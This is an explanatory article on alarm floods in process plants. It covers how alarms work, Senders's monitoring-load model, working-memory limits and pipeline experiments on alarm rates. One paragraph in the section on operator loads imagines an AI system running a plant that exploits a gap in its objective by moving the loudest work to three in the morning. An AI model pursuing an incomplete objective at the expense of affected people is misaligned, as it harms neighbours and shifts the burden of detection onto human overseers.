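# Alarm floods and the limits of attention when one person monitors many variables

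## Operators, alarms and alarm floods

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms reach the operator of an industrial process faster than one person can deal with them. By convention a flood starts when more than ten new alarms appear in ten minutes. The term is used in process industries such as oil refining, chemicals and power generation. Investigators of major incidents in these industries have often listed a poor alarm system as a contributing factor, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

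### From a reading to an alarm

An operator watches a process from a control room, or from comparable controls, and intervenes when it departs from what the people running the plant want. Most of the time the operator does not control the process by hand. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a small simulated plant that makes acetone from isopropanol in a heated reactor and then separates the product in a distillation column. Its instruments supply 34 measurements of process variables, which are the temperatures, pressures, liquid levels and compositions that change as the process runs. Eight automatic controllers hold eight of the plant's variables near their targets, for example by opening a vent valve a little when the reactor pressure rises. A separate protective system of eleven automatic functions cuts the heating, or stops the whole plant, when a variable reaches a dangerous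 value.

The operator works between the controllers and the protective system. Controllers correct small disturbances but cannot switch to a spare pump, and the protective system often protects the equipment by stopping production. When Vyas and Mercangöz ran twenty fault scenarios on the plant with only these two systems acting, eighteen ended in a plant stop. To prevent a stop, the operator has to work out which piece of equipment has failed and act before a variable reaches its protective limit.

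Operators outside the chemical industry do much the same job. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the control-room operators at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, as first responders. They diagnose and fix what they can, call in a machine expert for the rest, and tune the particle beam between incidents. According to the style guide, they need alarms because an accelerator has far too many parameters and components for people to watch every one.

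An alarm is a signal of a fault or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. The reactor in the simulated plant normally runs at 3.0 bar. At 4.0 bar the protective system stops the heating and opens the vents, and at 4.35 bar it stops the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz set their alarm limits short of the protective limits, so that the operator is warned while there is still time to act. If the alarm limit on reactor pressure is 3.6 bar, software turns the alarm on at the first reading of 3.6 or higher. The alarm clears only when the pressure falls below a lower value, say 3.5 bar, because otherwise a pressure hovering near 3.6 would set it off repeatedly. In general, a high alarm with limit *L* and margin *h* comes on when the reading is at least *L* and clears when the reading falls below *L* − *h*.

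Older control rooms did the same thing in hardware. A diagram in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 review, *Advanced Alarm Systems*, shows a sensor connected to an electronic switch, which triggers the alarm display when the reading passes its limit. In both cases, the alarm starts with a measurement. Fermilab staff told interviewers that the weather changes how some magnets bend the beam. No instrument measures this effect directly, so the operators have a daily weather report on the control-room wall and must infer why the beam is slightly off.

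When an alarm comes on, a horn typically sounds and a light or a line of text flashes. The operator then acknowledges it, which the IEC defines as an action that confirms recognition of the alarm. On a typical panel, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), this stops the horn and turns the flashing light steady, and the light stays on until the variable is back to normal. Acknowledging an alarm doesn't change anything in the plant. In the simulated acetone plant, for example, it neither alters the process nor releases a protective shutdown. According to Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm*, an overloaded operator may acknowledge alarms without looking at them. A log of acknowledged alarms is therefore weak evidence that anybody understood them.

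Responding to an alarm takes longer than noticing it. According to Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, the operator has to detect the alarm, investigate the cause, decide on an action, take it, and then check whether it worked. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets is harder to diagnose. Too much may be coming in through any of the inlets, too little may be leaving through any of the outlets, or both. The six flows can combine to give 63 possible explanations, and the operator has to compare the trends with what each flow should be at that moment. A person might manage only a few alarms of that kind in an hour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore wants every alarm to have a defined response, and a limit that leaves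 the operator enough time to carry it out.

### Why alarms multiplied

Until the 1990s, physical alarm panels limited the number of alarms in most control rooms without anyone having to plan it. Hollifield (2021), in *The Evolution of Alarm Management*, describes the old alarm system as essentially a box of light bulbs on the wall, in which each alarm had at least a marginal justification. *How did we get in this mess*, a blog post by the vendor Hexagon, lists wiring, tubing and plastic engraving among the tasks needed to add an alarm. Space was also limited, so adding an alarm to a full panel could mean removing an old one.

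Plants then replaced the panels with distributed control systems, networks of computers that run the controllers and show the whole process on screens. A screen can hold a scrolling alarm list of any length. A simple temperature sensor now comes with about a dozen types of alarm, Hollifield writes, and an engineer turns each of them on by ticking a box. Many engineers did so freely. Hexagon recalls that when the manufacturer offered a high alarm, a high-high alarm and a third one above that on the same reading, people assumed that each must be there for a good reason. Chemical Processing's *Distributed Control Systems* (2005) also complains that the new systems arrived with neither discipline nor any cost for adding alarms. Adding an alarm now took the engineer little effort, but the operator still had to answer it.

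The number of alarms grew very large. Offshore Engineer reports that the control system on one offshore platform had more than 5,000 points with at least one alarm, and over 10,000 alarms in all. Hollifield finds plants where thousands of alarms a day are common. Some of this history comes from vendors and consultants who earn money by trimming alarm systems, so their accounts of the worst plants deserve some caution. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no such financial interest, and its review reported that the most significant problem with alarm systems identified in the literature was the number of messages reaching the operator at once.

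The number of alarms matters more because they often go off together. They do so because engineers set them one measurement at a time, with limits that suit a plant in normal running. A low pressure that means trouble at full production is expected during start-up, but the alarm still sounds unless somebody has programmed an exception. A contributor to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, says that floods occur most often when a process changes from one state to another.

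### One fault, two dozen alarms

A breakdown is one such change, and it can set off many alarms quickly. Suppose a pump moves liquid from a feed drum through a heater, where the flow divides among four parallel tubes, and then into a distillation column. The pump trips, meaning that it stops without anyone shutting it off.

| Time since the trip | Part of the plant | New alarms | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
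| 10 seconds | Pump | Pump stopped; outlet pressure low; feed flow low; feed flow very low | 4 |
| 1 minute | Heater tubes | Flow low in each of four tubes; temperature high in each of four tubes | 12 |
| 2 minutes | Heater | Automatic shutdown; fuel valve closed; fuel pressure low | 15 |
| 5 minutes | Feed drum | Level high; level very high | 17 |
| 10 minutes | Column | Bottom level low; bottom level very low; bottom temperature low; top pressure low; overhead drum level low; two product flows low | 24 |

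All 24 alarms are correct, and one broken pump caused them all. An operator who reads the first alarm and starts the spare pump within half a minute may avoid most of what follows. An operator who turns to the screen after six minutes finds that a heater has shut down, a drum is close to overflowing and a column is running short of liquid. If the list puts the newest alarm at the top, the alarm that shows the cause is now at the bottom.

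Real plants behave like this because pipes and heat connect their variables. A fault spreads along those connections, and the alarms usually follow in the same order. This order is regular enough that the method in *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) uses an alarm log to infer how the plant is connected. To an operator in a hurry, though, each alarm looks like a separate job. Vyas and Mercangöz warn against treating alarms this way, since a single equipment fault can raise several alarms while the controllers are already compensating as much as possible. Raising the flow target in the four heater tubes would achieve nothing while the pump is stopped.

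The alarm rate is the number of new alarms presented to one operator in a period, usually ten minutes. It excludes alarms that were already on and alarms presented to other operators. The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm flood as an alarm rate greater than the operator can effectively manage, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as the usual threshold. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between ten and five serves the same purpose as the margin on the pressure alarm. Without it, a rate that varied between nine and eleven would count as a series of short floods. By this measure, the broken pump starts a flood within its first minute.

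Ten alarms in ten minutes is a convention and doesn't necessarily match what people can handle. Hollifield thinks an operator can keep up with that rate only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. Real floods also go far beyond it. A Honeywell researcher said in Control Global's *User interfaces should empower operators* that several manufacturers had seven or eight hours a month in which operators received 100 or more alarms in ten minutes.

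The short counting period matters because averages over longer periods hide floods. Hollifield imagines a week with an average of 138 alarms a day, or just under one every ten minutes, a rate many managers would welcome. The same week contains one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. About a quarter of the week's alarms arrive in those 70 minutes, when the operator has the least time to deal with each one.

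### Four loads on one person

People who say that an operator has too much to watch may mean any of four things:

- The number of variables watched. The operator has to look at each reading often enough to catch a change, and the share of working time that this takes is the monitoring load. It is there on a silent night with no alarms at all.
- The alarm rate. It can be high when hardly anything is wrong, since one faulty sensor whose reading flickers across its limit can set off the same alarm twenty times in ten minutes.
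- The share of alarms that need no action. An alarm that is false, repeated or redundant, or that calls for nothing, is a nuisance alarm. Two operators may each receive six alarms an hour and be in very different positions if five of the six are false for one of them.
- The number of variables that someone must weigh together to reach a decision. The tank with six pipes raises one alarm, and its operator has to hold six flows in mind to explain it.

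A change that reduces one load can leave another unchanged. Deleting false alarms lowers the alarm rate, but the operator with the six flows still has to compare them. The two loads also need separate evidence, because an experiment on how many dials a person can monitor does not show how many alarms that person can answer in an hour.

A related problem arises when people put an AI system in charge of a task and give it an objective that leaves things out. Suppose a company tells a system to run a plant at the highest output for the lowest energy bill, and nobody thinks to mention noise. Electricity is cheaper at night and nothing in the objective counts against waking the neighbours, so the system moves the loudest work to three in the morning. A more capable system would find more savings of this kind, and researchers have a formal model of when losses like the neighbours' are to be expected.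 Someone has to notice the problem, trace it to the gap in the objective and amend the objective while the plant keeps running. The same person may also have to catch the next omission, which may concern something else entirely.

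## How many variables one person can watch and weigh together

Watching many readings and weighing several of them together are two of the four loads on an operator, and both can be heavy even when no alarm sounds. Their limits differ in size and in how abruptly performance falls once a person exceeds them.

### How often a reading needs a look

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist John Senders worked out how much of a person's time it takes to monitor a set of instruments. He began with the sampling theorem from communication theory. Engineers describe a varying signal as a sum of waves and call the frequency of the fastest wave the signal's bandwidth, *W*. Someone who samples the signal at least 2*W* times a second can reconstruct all of it. With fewer than two samples per cycle, a fast wave and a slow wave can pass through the same points, so no one can tell from the samples which wave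 was there.

Senders assumed that a person reads one dial at a time, so every look has a cost in seconds. If a look takes *d* seconds, including the time to move the eyes, the signal occupies 2*Wd* of every second. The monitoring load is the sum over all *n* signals:

load = 2*W*₁*d*₁ + 2*W*₂*d*₂ + … + 2*W*ₙ*d*ₙ

A load of 1 means that the operator spends every moment looking, so nobody can sustain a higher one.

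Suppose each reading has a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz, so its fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds per cycle. The operator then has to look at it every 10 seconds. At half a second per look, each reading takes up 5% of the operator's time, and 20 readings take up all of it. With 40 readings the load is 2, meaning they require twice the time available, and the operator misses half the necessary looks.

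When the number of readings doubles from 20 to 40, the operator gets to each one every 20 seconds instead of every 10, but the effect on what the operator misses depends on how long a problem lasts. If a reading goes wrong and stays wrong for a minute, the operator still notices, on average about 5 seconds later than before. If it goes wrong for only 15 seconds, the operator would always have caught it with 20 readings but now misses it a quarter of the time. This limit is gradual, since each extra reading makes the operator a little slower to notice problems and a little more likely to miss brief ones.

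The length of a look depends on how exact the reading has to be. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, give the formula

*d* = *K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*

where *A* is the typical size of the signal's swings, *E* is the error the operator can tolerate, *K* is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and *C* covers moving the eyes and settling them on the dial. They considered 0.2 seconds per bit a reasonable value for *K*. If *C* is 0.1 seconds, a half-second look is long enough to read a signal to within a quarter of its usual swing. Reading it to within a sixteenth takes 0.9 seconds, and an operator who could keep up with 20 readings can now keep up with only 11.

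Delays start well before the load reaches 1, because two readings may need a look at the same moment and one has to wait. Senders and his co-authors therefore proposed treating the instruments as a queue in front of a single server. If the needs arise at random and every look takes half a second (*d*), the standard formula gives an average wait of *d* × load / 2(1 − load). The wait is a quarter of a second at a load of 0.5, a little over two seconds at 0.9, and almost five seconds at 0.95. The formula leaves out the time an operator spends answering the telephone, writing up the log and adjusting the plant. Twenty readings is therefore an upper limit in the example and would be a poor staffing target.

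### What people watching dials actually do

Senders published a test of the idea in 1964, and *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes it. Five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a set value. The pointers' bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz. The students did this for an hour a day over 30 days, and a camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 compared with the 2 that the theorem predicts.

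This good fit may be partly due to the set-up. The sampling theorem applies to reconstructing a whole signal, whereas the students only had to notice when a pointer went too far. Senders and colleagues later pointed out that the two tasks led to the same pattern of looking because all the signals had the same power and limits. If either had differed between signals, looks would not have been proportional to bandwidth.

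In their own experiment, high-school students with about ten hours of practice watched six dials. In earlier research, a look took about 0.4 seconds on average, so a person can make 2.5 looks a second and keep up with bandwidths that add up to 1.25 hertz. The experimenters chose six bandwidths that add up to 1.20 hertz, nearly a full load. The table gives the averages for the three students whose recordings came out properly. The last column includes an estimate of repeated looks, because two looks in a row at one dial appear on film as one long look.

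| Bandwidth (hertz) | Looks needed per second | Looks seen on film | Looks after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The students looked at faster dials more often, as predicted, but spread their looks too evenly. They gave the slowest dial more than three times the looks it needed and the fastest one too few. Senders and his co-authors suspected that forgetting was part of the reason. The slowest dial needs a look only about every 17 seconds, and by then a person with five other dials to read may have forgotten where the pointer was and look again, even though it has hardly moved.

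Eisma and colleagues were the first to repeat the six-dial experiment closely, using 86 university students, an eye tracker and seven 90-second videos. Their participants distributed looks almost exactly as Senders's had, with a slope of about 0.6 in both studies when consecutive looks at one dial were counted as a single look. The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time, although Senders's calculations put the task just within human capacity. Scores rose from 47.5% in the first video to 51.2% in the last. The students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, so trained operators would presumably do better.

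The eye tracker also recorded where each pointer was during each look, which Senders's film could not do. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving pointers, so they were not checking the dials on a fixed schedule. The 2*W* rule is therefore a reasonable guide to how much watching a set of signals needs on average, but it does not describe well how a person decides where to look next.

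### Slow signals, linked signals and signals near their limits

Slow signals need little watching. If the readings in the example had a bandwidth of 0.005 hertz instead of 0.05, each would need a look every 100 seconds, and the operator could in principle keep up with 200 of them. Ten of the faster readings and 100 of the slower ones would also make a full load. The simulated acetone plant in the previous section has 34 measurements. If all of them moved at 0.05 hertz, the load would be 1.7, and at 0.005 hertz it would be 0.17. The number of variables on a screen is therefore a poor measure of the monitoring load unless one also knows how fast they move. The dial experiments suggest that slow signals reduce the load by less than this, since people look at them more often than they need to. A trend line showing the last few minutes of a reading should help, because the operator no longer has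 to remember the earlier values.

Signals that move together can also lower the load. In the heater with four parallel tubes, the four flows normally rise and fall together, so an operator can check one reading instead of four and still learn most of what the others would show. This doesn't work when a single tube blocks, which is the kind of event the operator is there to catch.

People don't automatically make this saving either. Senders and his co-authors trained their students on a panel where two dials had a correlation of 0.9, so knowing one reading left only 19% of the variance in the other unexplained. By the formula for the length of a look, a student who reads the two dials in succession should look at the second for about a quarter of a second less. The students spent about 7% less time on the pair than the experimenters expected for two independent signals. Four of the five never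 noticed that the dials were linked, so a link that nobody has pointed out can evidently go unnoticed for hours. Senders and his co-authors expected pilots and plant operators, who know why their instruments move together, to make more use of such links.

How close a reading is to its limit matters as well. Someone who sees a pressure at its normal value can safely look away for longer than someone who sees it close to the limit. Jerome Elkind, one of the co-authors of the 1966 report, worked out how much longer. Let the reading vary around its normal value with standard deviation *σ*, let *L* be the distance from normal to the limit, and let *ρ*(*τ*) be the correlation between the reading now and the reading *τ* seconds later. If the operator now sees a departure of *Y* from normal, the best forecast for *τ* seconds later is *ρ*(*τ*)*Y*, with an uncertainty of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*(*τ*)²). The next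 look is due when

*ρ*(*τ*)*Y* + *nσ*√(1 − *ρ*(*τ*)²) = *L*

where *n* expresses how much risk the operator accepts.

With a limit 1.8 standard deviations from normal, a risk of about 2% (*n* = 2), and a correlation that decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 seconds, the operator can wait 50 seconds after a normal reading before looking again. After a reading halfway to the limit, the operator can wait only 9 seconds. At half a second per look, checking 100 readings at their normal values takes all of the operator's time. If ten of them drift halfway to their limits, checking takes about 1.4 times the time available, although the screens still display the same 100 readings and no alarm has sounded. A disturbance in a connected plant moves many readings at once, so monitoring and diagnosis become harder at the same time.

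### Long watches

The people in these experiments were fresh. The high-school students rested after every ten minutes of practice, and the seven videos in the 2018 study lasted ten and a half minutes in total. A control-room shift lasts many hours, most of them quiet. Psychologists call the fall in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Its size depends on how rare and how conspicuous the signals are and on how long the watch lasts, so no single percentage applies to every control room.

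An equipment failure in the 1966 experiment suggests one way attention lapses. The pointer on the fastest dial stopped moving while the camera was filming one of the students. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, and spent the extra time on the other five dials. This was sensible, since the stopped dial gave her no new information, and it differs from fatigue. But an operator whose tank level has been steady for months has the same reason to stop checking it. One student and one broken dial cannot establish how much an operator would miss late in a shift, and the dial experiments probably overstate how well people monitor over longer periods.

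### Weighing variables together

An operator can watch 20 slow readings by checking them one at a time. But when the meaning of each reading depends on the others, the operator has to hold them in working memory, the small store in which a person keeps information while using it.

Working memory holds about four chunks, according to an influential 2001 estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. A chunk is anything a person remembers as one unit, so a familiar telephone code counts as one chunk, while the same digits in an unfamiliar order count as several. The estimate applies when people cannot rehearse, for example by silently repeating a list. In tests where a string of spoken digits stops without warning, people can usually recall only the last three to five.

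Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, apply the estimated limit of four to submarine crew members who have to review an AI system's explanations of security alerts. They write that going over the limit makes thinking collapse rather than just slow down. Their paper proposes a design for such a system and does not test anyone's memory, so the claim rests on the older research they cite.

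The evidence is more direct for problems in which people have to relate several variables to each other. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, and looked for participants with expertise in this kind of task. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, extra heating may raise the pressure in a reactor more when the vent is closed than when it is open. If the size of that difference depends on the feed rate, three variables interact. If the influence of the feed rate depends in turn on whether the catalyst is fresh, four variables interact.

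The experimenters chose interactions because people can't easily break them into smaller problems. Someone who considers only the heating and the vent will get the wrong answer whenever the feed rate changes the relationship between them. If every variable has two possible values, each added variable also doubles the number of combinations, from 8 in a three-way interaction to 16 in a four-way and 32 in a five-way.

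| Interacting variables | Performance |
|---|---|
| Three | Best of the three levels, in both accuracy and speed |
| Four | Significantly less accurate and slower than with three |
| Five | No better than guessing |

Halford and colleagues concluded that a person can process at most about four variables together. Their university, the University of Queensland (2005), reported that participants' confidence fell along with their performance. This is mildly reassuring, because someone who feels lost may ask for help.

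The limit on weighing variables together is much sharper than the limit on watching them. In the earlier example, an operator who goes from 20 readings to 21 misses one look in 21, but a person who goes from four interacting variables to five can no longer solve the problem, at least when working only from a graph. Performance already declines between three variables and four, so even four is not comfortable.

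Cowan's estimate of four is for how many units a person can retain, while the four in the graph experiment is how many variables a person can relate. Somebody could remember the values of four variables and still fail to work out how they interact.

Many problems in a plant involve more than four variables without running into this limit. In the tank with six pipes, an operator can compare each flow with its expected value, which takes time but requires only one comparison at once. If the right value for each flow depends on the other five, the operator has to consider all six together. The limit therefore applies to the number of variables the operator must still consider together after breaking the problem into the smallest parts that give the right answer. Counting the readings on the screen would overstate that number.

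### Do experts and better displays get round the limits?

Experienced operators might get past these limits by grouping variables, because they know their plant. They see four low flows, four high temperatures and a stopped pump as a single event. Cowan's estimate allows for this because it counts chunks and sets no fixed limit on how much a chunk contains.

K. D. Duncan's research on plant operators, published in 1972, supports the idea up to a point. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues report in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that when seven alarms came up at once, a skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them and often used only one. The operator's skill lay in rules of thumb that narrowed the problem to a few possible causes. The operator then followed the most likely path and checked selected readings along the way.

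This is thin evidence for a limit of four. Stanton and his co-authors take the observation from a 1974 paper by Andow and Lees, who took it from Duncan. An observer also can't see directly which alarms a person has used. The operator may have stopped at four because four were enough. If one pump has failed and set off seven alarms, the first alarm may well be all a good operator needs. On that reading, the expert held no more in mind than a novice would, but knew which alarms could be left out.

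The method works as long as the plant behaves as it usually does. A rule that directs the operator to the most likely fault will sometimes lead to the wrong one when an unlikely fault has occurred or two faults happen together. The operator then has to go back to the readings the rule left out and work out how they fit together without a familiar pattern to group them. Grouping therefore helps most with faults operators have seen or practised.

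A good display can also help, and the dial experiments give some indirect evidence of how much. In the 2018 study, Eisma and colleagues rearranged the same six bandwidths on the screen. Students caught 52.9% of the crossings when the fastest dials were in the middle and 48.1% when the layout required the most eye movement. With the better layout, how often they looked at each dial was also closer to the rate given by the sampling theorem. The gain of about five percentage points is useful, but nearly half of the crossings still got no timely response.

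Being able to see all the dials at once had a larger effect. In *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023), 33 students watched the videos once in full and once through a round window that followed their gaze and hid every dial except the one they were looking at. They caught 46.8% of the crossings with the full view and 31.1% with the window. The window also nearly eliminated their tendency to look at faster dials more often. With the full view, the students had apparently noticed movement in their peripheral vision and then looked at it.

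Part of the difference may come from caution, since students with the window pressed the key less often overall and made fewer false presses. But they still missed many more crossings. The comparison is relevant to how control rooms have changed. Old panels kept every instrument in view, while a control system that divides the plant among separate screen pages hides most readings most of the time, much as the window did. An overview display brings the important readings back into view, so the operator can notice movement without deliberately checking for it. But six dials on a monitor are much simpler than a refinery, and the students had at most a few minutes of practice, so the figures don't show how many more faults a plant's operators would catch.

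Overview displays of this kind mainly help with watching. They reduce the number of deliberate looks and the distance the eyes have to travel, but an operator who can see five interacting variables on one screen still has to work out how they interact. To help with that, the display would have to combine some of the variables itself. For the tank, it could subtract the three outflows from the three inflows and plot the result, giving the operator one number to compare with the change in level. But designers have to know in advance which variables belong together, so an operator who meets a combination they didn't foresee still has to weigh the variables unaided.

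## How fast alarms can arrive before responses suffer

Trained operators on a simulated pipeline kept up with 25 alarms in ten minutes and began to fall behind at 30. Plants generally accept much lower limits: one or two alarms in ten minutes during steady running, and fewer than ten after an upset, a disturbance that pushes the plant out of its normal state. Industry committees settled on those limits before the pipeline experiments.

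### The recommended rates and where they came from

In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published the guide to alarm systems that engineers usually call EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation's 2009 standard, ISA-18.2, uses largely the same figures. The rates below come from Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, except the figure of ten during steady running, which comes from Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010).

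| Situation | EEMUA 191 (1999) | ISA-18.2 (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, alarms per ten minutes | Under 1 is the goal; 2 is manageable; 5 probably demands too much; 10 is very likely to be unacceptable | 1 to 2 |
| After an upset, alarms in the first ten minutes | Under 10 is manageable; more than 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 in any ten minutes |

VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* gives 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes, as the most an operator can manage over the long term. It makes sense for the limit to be lower during steady running than after an upset, because the operator also has to watch readings, adjust the plant and talk to people in the field for a whole shift. After an upset, most of that work can wait for a while.

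People close to both documents say the numbers came from experience. VanCamp, who works for the control-system maker Emerson and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the targets rest largely on what the participating companies had found in practice. David Strobhar, chief human factors engineer at Beville Engineering, told Automation World that EEMUA's targets were generally consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. Beville belongs to the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of oil and chemical companies, equipment vendors and universities. The center paid for the pipeline experiments, and Strobhar takes part in its work, so he had a reason to stress the lack of earlier evidence. But VanCamp also calls for more operator research to check the targets.

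EEMUA had some data. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) describes its guide as based substantially on a report that Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson wrote for HSE. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) presents the results of their survey of chemical and power plants. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the HSE report concluded that alarm problems like those at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, which exploded in 1994, were widespread in industry and preventable. Chemical Processing puts the average alarm rate in HSE's study at five in ten minutes.

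A survey like this shows how many alarms operators receive, but finding out how many they can handle requires varying the rate and measuring how their responses change. EEMUA's goal of less than one alarm in ten minutes was therefore a judgement about how far plants should reduce the rate from five.

Atkinson traces how another number from the same report came to be presented with fewer caveats. Bransby and Jenkinson included a questionnaire in which operators place each alarm in one of five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". They combined the answers into a score, using weights they called fairly arbitrary. The first edition of EEMUA 191 suggested a target of less than 2.0 for this score and said it was based on industrial experience, but left out the remark about the weights. The third edition, in 2013, still had the target but not the warning about its basis.

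When Atkinson tested the EEMUA 191 questionnaire on alarm usefulness, operators' ratings agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Thirteen qualified operators rated identical alarms in one plant simulator exercise, and six did so in another. The two groups scored 0.18 and 0.20 for agreement, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A common minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. The recommended alarm rates may be sounder than the usefulness score, but a number can stay in EEMUA 191 for years without anyone testing it.

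EEMUA released a fourth edition in December 2024. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a new structure, terminology that matches the current standards, and new material on remote sites. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) still has separate benchmarks for the long-term average rate and for the period after a major upset, and it classes alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust. None of these changes is a new test of how many alarms an operator can handle.

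*Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) reports that some experienced engineers thought neither of EEMUA's two main targets was realistic. An industry group, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, therefore collected 90 months of data from 37 consoles, each run by one operator. In normal operation the consoles averaged 2.3 alarms in ten minutes, with a median of 1.77, so many of them were within the manageable range. But every console had at least one flood of ten or more alarms in ten minutes, and 60% had at least one of more than 100. Managers can use these figures to judge which target they can expect to meet, but the figures don't measure whether an operator who gets 12 alarms does any worse than one who gets eight.

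### Students and operators on a simulated pipeline

Experiments at Louisiana State University (LSU) directly tested how alarm rate affects responses. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, tested 39 student volunteers from engineering and construction management who had learned to use software that simulates a liquid pipeline. Each student went through ten scenarios of ten minutes, one for every combination of five alarm rates and two displays. One display listed the alarms in order of time and used colour to show their priority, while the other grouped them by priority. The experimenters measured how long students took to acknowledge each alarm and to start corrective action, and whether the action was right.

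The students responded about equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes. They were significantly slower at 20, and Uhack describes the decline between ten and 20 as severe. Their accuracy also varied significantly with the alarm rate and the display.

The size of the drop depended on the display. Strobhar told Automation World that at 20 alarms, students with the grouped list performed about 40% better than those with the chronological list. They responded faster to high-priority alarms by taking longer over low-priority ones. In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) later tested 31 people at 10 and 20 alarms and again found that the list's layout affected both speed and accuracy.

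The students showed no slowing between one alarm and ten, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. In a scenario with one alarm, each student gives only one response, so the average for each display comes from 39 responses at most. The experiment also jumped from ten alarms to 20, so the students may have begun to slow down at 11 or at 19. In the journal article of the same name, Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) recommend no more than one alarm a minute, the highest rate at which the students showed no slowing. This is a cautious choice, but the data don't show whether a limit of 12 or 15 alarms per scenario would work as well.

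The students' task also differed from a control-room flood in that each run lasted ten minutes and a third of the alarms had high priority. The next study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs. The mix of priorities followed EEMUA and ISA advice: 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low. The operators started at 15 alarms because the students had managed ten without trouble.

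| Alarms per ten minutes | Alarms in the hour | High-priority alarms in the hour | List in order of time | List grouped by priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 4 or 5 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 120 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | 150 | 7 or 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 180 | 9 | No | Yes |

The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Buddaraju found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms. At 30, unanswered alarms began to queue. According to Chemical Processing, the operators responded about equally fast to high- and medium-priority alarms and gave less time to minor ones. Buddaraju also measured accuracy, but the main result is about time and can't show how often an operator under pressure took the wrong action.

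The 19-second and 26-second times at the two ends of the table are hard to compare because the displays differed as well as the alarm rates. The grouped list had slightly better average times in this study, although the difference was not statistically significant. So operators would probably have been at least as slow if the 30 alarms had been listed in order of time.

The operators' test at 30 alarms was also easier than it sounds, because only one or two high-priority alarms arrived in ten minutes. The students got three or four at a rate of ten and six or seven at a rate of 20, so part of the operators' advantage may come from the easier mix. To check this, the experimenters gave the operators the students' test at rates of ten and 20. The two groups performed about the same at ten, but the operators were about twice as fast at 20, so their experience clearly helped, but only when the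 alarms came quickly.

In the Chemical Processing article, Strobhar and Craig Harvey, an LSU professor who worked on both studies, conclude that the EEMUA and ISA figures are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. They also warn that an alarm rate means little unless one knows what else the operator has to do.

### Does the queue keep growing?

If every alarm takes 26 seconds of work, 30 alarms need 780 seconds. Ten minutes has only 600. The operator can finish 600 / 26, or about 23, and seven are left over. In general, when *N* alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes *s* seconds, the number left over is

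*N* − 600/*s*

whenever that is more than zero. At 30 alarms the break-even point is 20 seconds each. An operator who is even slightly slower than that falls further behind in every ten-minute period. At 26 seconds, about 41 alarms would be waiting at the end of an hour. If the operator took them strictly in order, a new alarm would then wait some 18 minutes for attention.

This calculation depends on when the 26 seconds start. If they start when the operator turns to an alarm, they are all work, but if they start when the alarm comes on, they also include any time the operator spends dealing with something else first.

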